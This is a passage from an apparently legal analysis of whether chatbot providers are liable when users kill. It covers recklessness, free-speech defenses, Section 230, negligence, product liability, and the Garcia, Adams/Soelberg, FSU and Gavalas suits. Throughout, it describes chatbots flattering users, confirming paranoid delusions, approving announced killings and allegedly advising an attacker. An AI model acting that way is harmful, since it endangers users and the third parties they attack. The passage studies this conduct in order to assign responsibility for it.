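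Training a model to be agreeable is not careless in itself, since few people would use a chatbot that argued about everything. It becomes negligent if the provider never checks how the model responds to users who say they plan to kill someone. If staff see in tests that the model approves of killings, but keep rewarding agreement because it retains customers, the provider is probably reckless.

Ignoring test results is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. Suppose the model that approves of one announced killing in 50 would replace an older one that approves of one in 20. Releasing it would make users' potential victims safer, so the provider would have a good defense even though it knew about the remaining failures. Its defense would be much weaker if the old model was safer and the provider just wanted to meet a launch date.

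Providers sometimes have good reasons to relax safeguards. A filter that blocks all talk of violence also blocks novelists and people describing abuse they have suffered. But a company that removes a filter will struggle to say that it never thought of the danger the filter was built to address. The company may have acted reasonably if it tested a replacement first, but if it removed the filter without checking what would happen, the earlier safeguard is evidence of recklessness.

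A provider might also avoid testing so that it has no bad results to explain. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could treat this as willful blindness, a doctrine that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They are right that companies can run such tests, but the doctrine is narrower than their discussion implies. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that skipped the tests out of haste would be negligent, perhaps badly so, but not willfully blind.

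Gervais and Nay also report experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals through fifty trials full of obstacles. They argue that such findings make it harder for deployers to claim they didn't know how their systems behave. That is plausible for agents that negotiate or trade, but the findings are weak evidence of whether a provider knew that its chatbot would approve of violence. Tests of that behavior would be much better evidence.

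### What a company knows

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it what its people know. In the simplest case, a single employee learned of the risk while doing her job, and American courts will often treat her knowledge as the company's. English criminal law has traditionally been stricter and required that the person be senior enough to represent the company's directing mind.

Sometimes no single person in an organization knows enough to be culpable. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Gervais and Nay cite the case as an example of this "collective knowledge" doctrine.

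At a chatbot provider, one tester might know that the model replies approvingly to one in 50 announcements of a planned killing, while an analyst knows that users make 10,000 such announcements a week. Together, these facts imply about 200 approving replies a week. Recklessness is harder to establish by combining what different employees know. If the tester and the analyst never spoke, and the executive who approved the launch had heard from neither, it is doubtful that anyone consciously disregarded the danger. The company might still be negligent for keeping the tester and analyst apart. A similar difficulty arises when no employee has read an automatic flag, because the company holds information that nobody there knows.

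### Does the user's guilt reduce the provider's?

The planner with the grudge is fully culpable for killing his partner, but he may not be the only one responsible. Suppose that the provider had seen the test results and released the model anyway to meet its launch date. The release would have been reckless before he ever opened the app, and his decision to kill wouldn't change that.

The user's behavior can also reduce the provider's blame. If he had disguised his plan as the plot of a novel, even a careful provider might have missed it. The provider would then be less culpable because he deceived it, rather than because he is guilty of the murder.

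Suppose the deluded man who thinks his water is poisoned kills his partner after the chatbot has agreed with his suspicions for weeks. If he was severely psychotic, he may deserve little blame, but the blame does not automatically pass to the provider. If the provider's tests had shown that the model confirms delusions, it may be more culpable than in the planner's case, because it would have known that it was exposing people who could not easily correct the model's errors. But if it had tested for this, trained the model to question such beliefs, and could not have foreseen the failure, then nobody is much to blame for the death.

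| User | What the provider did | User's culpability | Provider's culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Ignored its test results | Full | High |
| Planner | Took reasonable care | Full | Little or none |
| Deluded | Ignored its test results | Low | High |
| Deluded | Took reasonable care | Low | Little or none |

Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed sum, because a family can recover its loss only once. Suppose a jury in the planner's case puts the loss at $1 million and assigns 80% of the fault to the killer and 20% to the provider. Under proportionate liability, the provider owes $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the provider is no more to blame, but the family can collect the whole $1 million from it, which matters if the killer is in prison with no money.

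Jurors may also assign some fault to the model, and the court then has to reassign that share. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm involving AI. Among those who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

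In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's share to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Across all the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Proportional scaling could explain most of that, but in 27% of the answers the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain.

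The study cannot show that people think of blame as a fixed sum, because it required participants' percentages to add up to 100. It also did not cover deliberate violence. A murdered partner would rarely be at fault, so in a trial over his death, jurors would be more likely to shift the model's share of the blame to the killer. Under proportionate liability, his family could then receive less than if jurors had treated the model's reply as the provider's own conduct.

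## Does free speech law protect what a chatbot says?

The provider will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds before an American jury can divide the fault for a killing. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting free speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have applied it to damages in private lawsuits as well as to prosecutions. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, the murdered business partner's family may have to show that the approving reply falls within an exception, the best known of which is for incitement.

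### The incitement test

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state can punish someone for advocating a crime only if he intends to cause "imminent lawless action" and his words are likely to produce it.

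*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strict the imminence requirement is. Police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess said they would take the street later. The court reversed his conviction for disorderly conduct, because at worst he had advocated breaking the law at some indefinite future time. He also had not addressed any particular person or group.

Threats are a separate exception, with a lower mental standard than incitement. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages that frightened her. The court held that prosecutors must show he was at least reckless about whether his messages would be taken as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan explained that incitement requires intent because it is so often close to political dissent. *Counterman* does not apply directly to a chatbot that approves of a user's plan,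 because the chatbot isn't threatening anyone. But the case shows that the court will accept a less culpable state of mind for some kinds of speech.

### A plan announced in private

Suppose the man with the grudge wrote on Monday that he would kill his partner on Friday. The family could easily argue that a crime was likely, since he had named the victim and the day. They would find it harder to argue that the crime was imminent. Friday is not an indefinite future time, but it is four days away, and the provider would cite *Hess*. If he had been in his car outside the partner's house when he wrote that he would kill his partner, the crime would clearly have been imminent.

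It seems odd for so much to depend on the day he wrote. The usual reason for requiring imminence is that other people can answer a bad argument with a better one if there is time. That makes sense for a speech at a rally, but nobody else hears a private conversation with a chatbot, so four more days may bring only more replies from the same chatbot.

The courts' rule on solicitation fits private encouragement better. People can go to prison for privately asking someone to commit a particular murder, even one planned for next month. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court read a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration as covering only intentional solicitation or facilitation of particular illegal acts. It said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value and is not protected by the First Amendment.

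This would solve the family's problem with imminence, but not the one with intention. The model may not have intentions, and the provider's staff probably never saw the conversation. The family's best response is to borrow Kagan's reasoning in *Counterman* and argue that approving of a private revenge killing is far from political dissent, so there is less reason to require intention. That argument has some force, but accepting it would require a court to go beyond what the Supreme Court has held.

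### Books, songs and a radio contest

Families have often sued publishers and broadcasters over violence or suicide, and they have usually lost. Five cases show what has made the difference.

| Case | What the defendant put out | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum v. RKO* (1975) | A live radio contest to find a traveling disc jockey | A teenager racing to reach him forced a stranger's car off the road, killing the driver | The family won |
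| *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) | A magazine article about a dangerous sexual practice, with warnings against trying it | A 14-year-old reader died | The family lost on appeal |
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | Ozzy Osbourne's recordings, including "Suicide Solution" | A 19-year-old listener killed himself | The family lost |
| *Rice v. Paladin Press* (1997) | A manual for contract killers | A reader murdered three people | The court allowed the claim, and the publisher later settled |
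| *James v. Meow Media* (2002) | Violent video games, a film and websites | A 14-year-old shot three students dead | The families lost |

The book in *Rice* gave detailed instructions for a particular crime. It also encouraged its readers, and the federal appeals court noted that it reassured them at points where they might hesitate. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court treated publishing the book with that intent as aiding and abetting murder, which *Brandenburg* does not protect, and warned that foreseeing misuse would not normally be enough. A chatbot provider is unlikely to concede that it intended its product to be used for crime.

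*Weirum* is more useful to the partner's family because the radio station never intended anyone to be hurt. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the family of a driver killed after the station negligently sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles for a small prize. The victim had no part in the contest, just as the partner may never have used the chatbot. The court also rejected the argument that the teenagers' own recklessness broke the chain of causation. It addressed the First Amendment in a few lines, reasoning that a defendant cannot escape liability for a physical injury just because he caused it with words.

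The family in *McCollum* relied on *Weirum* and lost. The California appeal court pointed out that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier, so there was no "real time" urging and no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. A chatbot that encourages a user does both, because it replies to him within seconds and its reply depends on what he has just said. Osbourne also could not have known that this listener was suicidal, whereas the man with the grudge had stated his plan in the message the chatbot was answering.

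The same difference weakens *James* as a precedent for providers. The appeals court decided the case mainly on Kentucky tort law, although it also saw serious constitutional problems with holding the makers of the games and the film liable. It thought the boy's reaction was too idiosyncratic for them to foresee. A provider can't make that argument if the user announced the killing beforehand.

The provider can still reasonably argue that *Weirum* is different. The radio station told its listeners exactly what to do, and the contest had little to do with ideas. The chatbot's reply to the man with the grudge, that his anger made sense and that it takes strength to stop waiting for others, sounds more like an opinion than an instruction. If the chatbot had told him to go on Friday, *Weirum* would be a much closer match.

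### Encouraging suicide and assisting it

The clearest American ruling on encouragement in private messages comes from Minnesota. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, looked for suicidal people online, pretended to be a suicidal young woman and urged them to kill themselves. Two of them, an English man and a Canadian student, died. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide, and the trial court convicted him of advising and encouraging both suicides.

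In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. Suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, so the exceptions for incitement and for speech that forms part of a crime did not apply. The ban on encouraging was also too broad, since it could cover someone who voiced support for a dying relative's choice to end their life. Assisting meant giving a particular person something they needed to end their life, which could include instructions. The court sent the case back, and the trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting one suicide and attempting to assist the other.

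The ruling gives OpenAI an argument in the California suits that rely on the state's ban on aiding or encouraging suicide. But it does not bind California's courts, and Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defense five years later.

Providers could not easily use the Minnesota ruling in a murder case. Murder is a crime, so a state could invoke the free speech exceptions that failed in Minnesota. A state therefore has more room to punish someone who encourages a murder, and intends it, than someone who encourages a suicide.

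### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

All this assumes that a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first prominent ruling on that question, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters, and attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*.

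The company moved to dismiss the case, comparing it to earlier failed suits over music, films, television and video games. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces part of the motion. The precedents the company cited included *McCollum* and a suit over the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

Judge Anne Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true at this stage. She accepted part of the company's argument, ruling that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men barred from buying beer. She noted that the chatbot has no constitutional rights because it is not a person.

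But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. Pointing out that courts protect video games and social media was not enough. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the company needed to explain how its chatbot was similar. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

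She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death survived. So did Garcia's claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing.

Conway allowed the product liability claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". That allowed Garcia's complaints about missing age checks and humanlike mannerisms. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Training a model to agree with users is a design choice, but when the model agrees with a man who plans a murder, the harm comes from what it says. A provider could fix the defect only by changing the content of its replies, so it would argue that the family was suing over ideas.

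Both sides described the order in their own favor. Garcia's lawyers wrote in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway did not decide that. A Character.AI spokesperson told Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all the company's arguments, which is a more accurate description of the order.

The question stayed open because a company cannot automatically appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties then settled out of court, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). One trial judge's provisional view doesn't bind other courts, so later plaintiffs can use it mainly as an example of a case that got past the First Amendment defense.

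### Is a model's output speech?

Free speech advocates quickly criticized the order. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and it supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that a model's output is speech because its developers make expressive choices when they build it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, adds the practical argument that the government could otherwise decide what AI may say.

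The opposing argument is that a chatbot's output has no human speaker trying to communicate anything, so there is no speech to protect. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as stitching words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

The lack of a speaker seems less decisive than Conway's order suggests, because listeners have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether its foreign senders had any rights. The comparison is imperfect because that propaganda had human authors. But if a state banned chatbots from criticizing the governor, it would be strange for a court to say that the First Amendment was irrelevant. Higher courts will probably protect at least some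 chatbot output. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that existing doctrine already does, using mainly pornography and political misinformation as examples. Mei regrets this result, warning that the First Amendment is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself".

If the output is speech, the partner's family could still win. The murder manual in *Rice* was a book written by a human being, and the court still let the case go ahead. The family would have to show that the approving reply falls within an exception, or persuade the court that *Weirum* covers it.

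A court order to cut off a particular user also raises the question of that user's speech rights. A stalking victim alleges that a man used ChatGPT to encode a death threat to her family, and she asked a court to order OpenAI to cut off his access. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points out that her lawyers did not discuss whether the order would violate the man's right to use ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI could cut him off voluntarily without raising that issue, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies.

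### The Florida State University suits

The argument has since reached a federal court in northern Florida, where Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked the court in autumn 2026 to dismiss three suits over the shooting. The company argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit.

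Older cases support OpenAI's point about facts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia could not recover damages from its publisher. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. One disputed answer was about what makes a shooting attract media attention. A journalist wrote that ChatGPT "advised" the gunman on this, and Reason objects that the word implies a recommendation.

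This defense works best against the allegation of practical help. It would not cover replies that approved of an attack, because approval is not factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that Joshi's suit alleges ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. The case resembles *Winter* if the chat logs contain only answers to ordinary questions, but it is closer to *Weirum* if they contain approval of a declared plan.

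*US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) predicts the same defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The defense seems weaker there, at least against the allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the police, because that allegation does not depend on what ChatGPT said.

Congress could make some of these suits easier. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The act would counter OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, but companies could still raise a First Amendment defense, because an ordinary law cannot override the Constitution.

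### Section 230

Internet companies have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a family generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. But a company loses this protection for content it helped create, even in part.

Section 230 does not fit a chatbot's reply well, because the provider's own model composes the reply. The provider could argue that the model only recombines other people's text in response to the user's prompt, but this argument is weak because no third party wrote the reply approving of the man's plan. It would be stronger if the chatbot had copied a passage from somebody's website. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect poetry or polemics generated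 by AI, but his remarks were not a ruling. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* calls the extent of the protection an open question. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss it.

The two defenses also conflict. A provider that tells the court the replies express its developers' choices can hardly argue that somebody else created them. It can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive the replies, as Character Technologies did.

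### England

English law protects speech less strongly than US law does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary to prevent crime or protect other people. An English court therefore weighs the speech against the harm, without first applying a test like *Brandenburg*.

In Melchert-Dinkel's case, Minnesota's ban on encouraging suicide was struck down under the First Amendment, but encouraging suicide is a crime in England, where one of the two people he encouraged lived. Under the Suicide Act 1961 as it now stands, a person who intentionally encourages a suicide can go to prison for up to 14 years, even if nobody attempts it. Encouraging a murder is also a crime in England, whether the speaker expects it in five minutes or next month.

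English judges still hesitate to award damages for words. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), a mother tried to stop her former husband, the pianist James Rhodes, from publishing a memoir about the abuse he had suffered as a child, because she feared it would harm their son. The UK Supreme Court let him publish, holding that a claim for deliberately causing someone psychological harm requires words directed at that person and an intention to cause at least severe distress. Recklessness is not enough. The ruling would not decide a claim by the partner's family, who would be suing for negligence over a death. But a provider would cite it to argue that courts should be slow to penalize words not meant to cause harm.

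## When must the company pay for a user's violence?

A family that overcomes a free speech defense still has to prove a claim under ordinary civil law. Families suing over violence by chatbot users have mostly relied on negligence and product liability, often in the same suit. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether a provider owes a duty of care to the people its users attack, or whether a chatbot's replies legally caused an attack. The rulings so far mostly concern which suits can continue and in which court.

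### What a negligence claim must prove

A family suing for negligence must prove that the provider owed the victim a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

Whether a duty exists can depend on how the court describes the provider's conduct. In California, people must take reasonable care that their own activities don't injure others. But a person who merely fails to protect someone from a third person usually owes no duty unless there is a special relationship, such as an innkeeper's with a guest. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. The US Olympic Committee had no special relationship with the athletes or the coach, so it owed them no duty to prevent the abuse.

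A provider will likewise want the court to see it as a company that failed to stop a dangerous man. The family will say that the provider's product made him more dangerous. In the invented case of the man who kills his former business partner, the chatbot's approving reply supports the family's description. If the chatbot had ignored the threat and just drafted his bank letter, the provider's description would fit better.

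The court would then ask whether a reasonable company would have done more. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard would cost a provider $2 million a year and prevent an average of one killing every two years. If a court values each death at $10 million, the safeguard would prevent $5 million in harm a year, and leaving it out would be careless.

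This calculation covers all the provider's users, so it does not depend on how determined any one killer was. The family must still show that the safeguard would have stopped this man.

### Design defects and missing warnings

A strict product liability claim requires proof that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

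Product liability can also help victims who never used the chatbot. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft veered into another vehicle. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a different one. Someone murdered by a partner who used a chatbot is like those bystanders, because the victim couldn't inspect the chatbot or choose a different one.

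A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about its dangers, a defect lawyers call failure to warn. This is separate from the duty to warn a likely victim or the authorities about a particular person's threat. In California, a manufacturer is liable for failure to warn only if it knew of the risk or could have discovered it from the scientific knowledge of the time. The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. That is hard if the user was deluded, because a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would probably not have persuaded him that it was wrong about his enemies.

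Design claims look more promising, especially when they concern a specific feature. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarizes a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human, but no human took over and the chatbot continued. If that is true, the message is easier to call a defect than an unwise remark would be.

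### Is a chatbot a product?

All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says that courts have traditionally hesitated to include software, and describes Judge Conway's ruling against Character Technologies as a sign that this is changing.

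Both sides can find support in the older cases. In *Winter*, the court held that the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools, like a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the compass, since people use it to get information and to get things done.

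Conway rejected the argument that software can never be a product, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains. Her approach resembles that of the federal court handling thousands of claims against social media companies, which looks at what each feature does instead of classifying the whole service. Plaintiffs also won verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 that held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases, however, concerned harm to young users, not violence by users against other people.

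If each feature is considered separately, a chatbot's memory would probably count as a product, because it is a function that stores what a user has said and reuses it later. The approving sentence sent to the man with the grudge looks more like expression.

If a court decides that the chatbot is not a product, the family can still sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the company was careless, which may not be hard if there is good evidence that it rushed its safety testing. Whether the chatbot is a product matters most when the company was careful and the chatbot failed anyway.

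A California law that took effect in January 2026 also bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. On August 5, 2025, he beat and strangled her, according to police, and then killed himself. In the months before, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

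Soelberg had posted several hours of videos showing these conversations. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and had been chosen for a divine purpose. The chatbot also agreed that a printer at home was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. He reportedly believed that he and the chatbot would be reunited after death, much as Chail had believed about Sarai.

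The public conversations contain no mention of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. When her estate sued, it said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. On the public evidence, ChatGPT confirmed the beliefs that made his mother seem dangerous but did not approve of attacking her. This closely resembles the invented case of the man who thinks his partner is poisoning his water. The missing messages could make ChatGPT seem either more or less culpable, and could show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was an enemy.

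Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to stay in the conversation even when it involved "imminent real-world harm". It also alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overrode objections. OpenAI's initial statement did not address these allegations. It called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and listed improvements to ChatGPT. If the estate can prove its claims about testing, it will have strong evidence of negligence, because the company would have known it was skipping precautions its own staff wanted.

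The two estates have sued separately.

| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | First County Bank, the executor | Emily Lyons, the administrator |
| Main subject | Adams's killing | Soelberg's suicide |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Filed | December 11, 2025 | December 29, 2025 |
| Main defendants | OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft | OpenAI and Altman |

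Both estates bring claims for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Lyons also alleges that ChatGPT's memory deepened Soelberg's psychosis by building on earlier conversations, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That wording closely follows California's consumer expectation test.

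Under the other test, which weighs dangers against benefits, the estates could cite GPT-5 as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI released it two days after the deaths, with changes meant to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that some users complained the new model had lost too much of its personality, and that the old model's warmth was a real benefit.

The choice of court affects how the estates can use this evidence. California allows plaintiffs in strict liability cases to rely on safety improvements made after an injury. Federal rules generally don't allow such evidence to prove a defect, though a judge can admit it if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible.

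### What the April 2026 order decided

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or put it on hold because the state suit was so similar. Under a doctrine named after a 1976 case about the Colorado River, a federal court can sometimes defer to a state court that is already handling the same dispute.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. He also criticized OpenAI for repeatedly misstating the law by suggesting that he had to step aside. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused either death. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the outcome as "Motion to Dismiss Denied" on its page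 *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*. That is correct, but readers could easily think the judge had found her claims legally sound.

Seeborg pointed out that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks may also have differed. A company might know from its tests that its model endangers suicidal users but have no evidence that users are attacking their relatives. It could then be liable for failing to warn about the first danger but not the second, even though the same conversations preceded both deaths.

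Judge William Orrick now has the federal case. The state case is part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which Judge Stephen Murphy created in February 2026 with *Order Re* (Murphy, 2026). The proceeding began with twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither estate's case appears to have produced a ruling on liability.

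### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in April 2025. *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on when and where he could find the most potential victims.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, announced her suit in May 2026. In August, Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

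In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360 reports that the company said it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

OpenAI may struggle to win at this stage by arguing that it didn't know of the danger, because the judge has to assume that Joshi's factual allegations are true. A question about when a building is busy reveals almost nothing by itself, but it means much more if the user has also been asking about guns and past shootings. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on whether the court considers each question separately or reads the conversation as a whole, and on whether a careful company would have had a system that assessed whole conversations. OpenAI would find it harder to make this argument in the Tumbler Ridge suits,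 where the plaintiffs say it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

The duty-to-warn argument concerns OpenAI's failure to act, but Joshi can reply that she is also suing over what ChatGPT did. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a duty of care arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others. In that case, a man was hurt when his digging machine hit an electric cable in an area the power company had marked as safe. If a court sees ChatGPT's answers as conduct that created such a risk, Joshi can establish a duty of care without showing that OpenAI should have called the police.

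OpenAI could also argue that the gunman would have attacked people anyway. This defense is weaker if the prosecutors are right about ChatGPT's advice. Suppose he had already decided on a shooting but chose the time and place because of what the chatbot told him. Without that advice, he might have attacked at another hour or in another building. The relevant question for Chabba's family is whether Chabba would still have died, and he might not have been there. Practical help can therefore be a factual cause of a particular death even when the decision to kill came first. This argument is much harder to make about approval alone, unless the approval affected when the gunman went.

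Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who opened the criminal investigation into OpenAI, also sued the company and Altman in June 2026. On September 28, he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopts further safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the safeguards would come from third parties, and that he also wants to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors. OpenAI does not appear to have been criminally charged, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on the September request.

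### Gavalas, Texas and North Carolina

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, started using Google's Gemini in August 2025. His father alleges that Gemini sent his son to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport and leave no witnesses or records (O'Brien, 2026). Gavalas later killed himself.

Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence but that the company's models are "not perfect". Google also says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to crisis hotlines several times. These referrals may show that Google took some care, but they are hard to reconcile with its claim about role-play. If the system detected enough distress to offer a hotline, why did it continue the fantasy? However, a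 simple keyword filter might have triggered the referrals, in which case they are weak evidence of what the system could detect.

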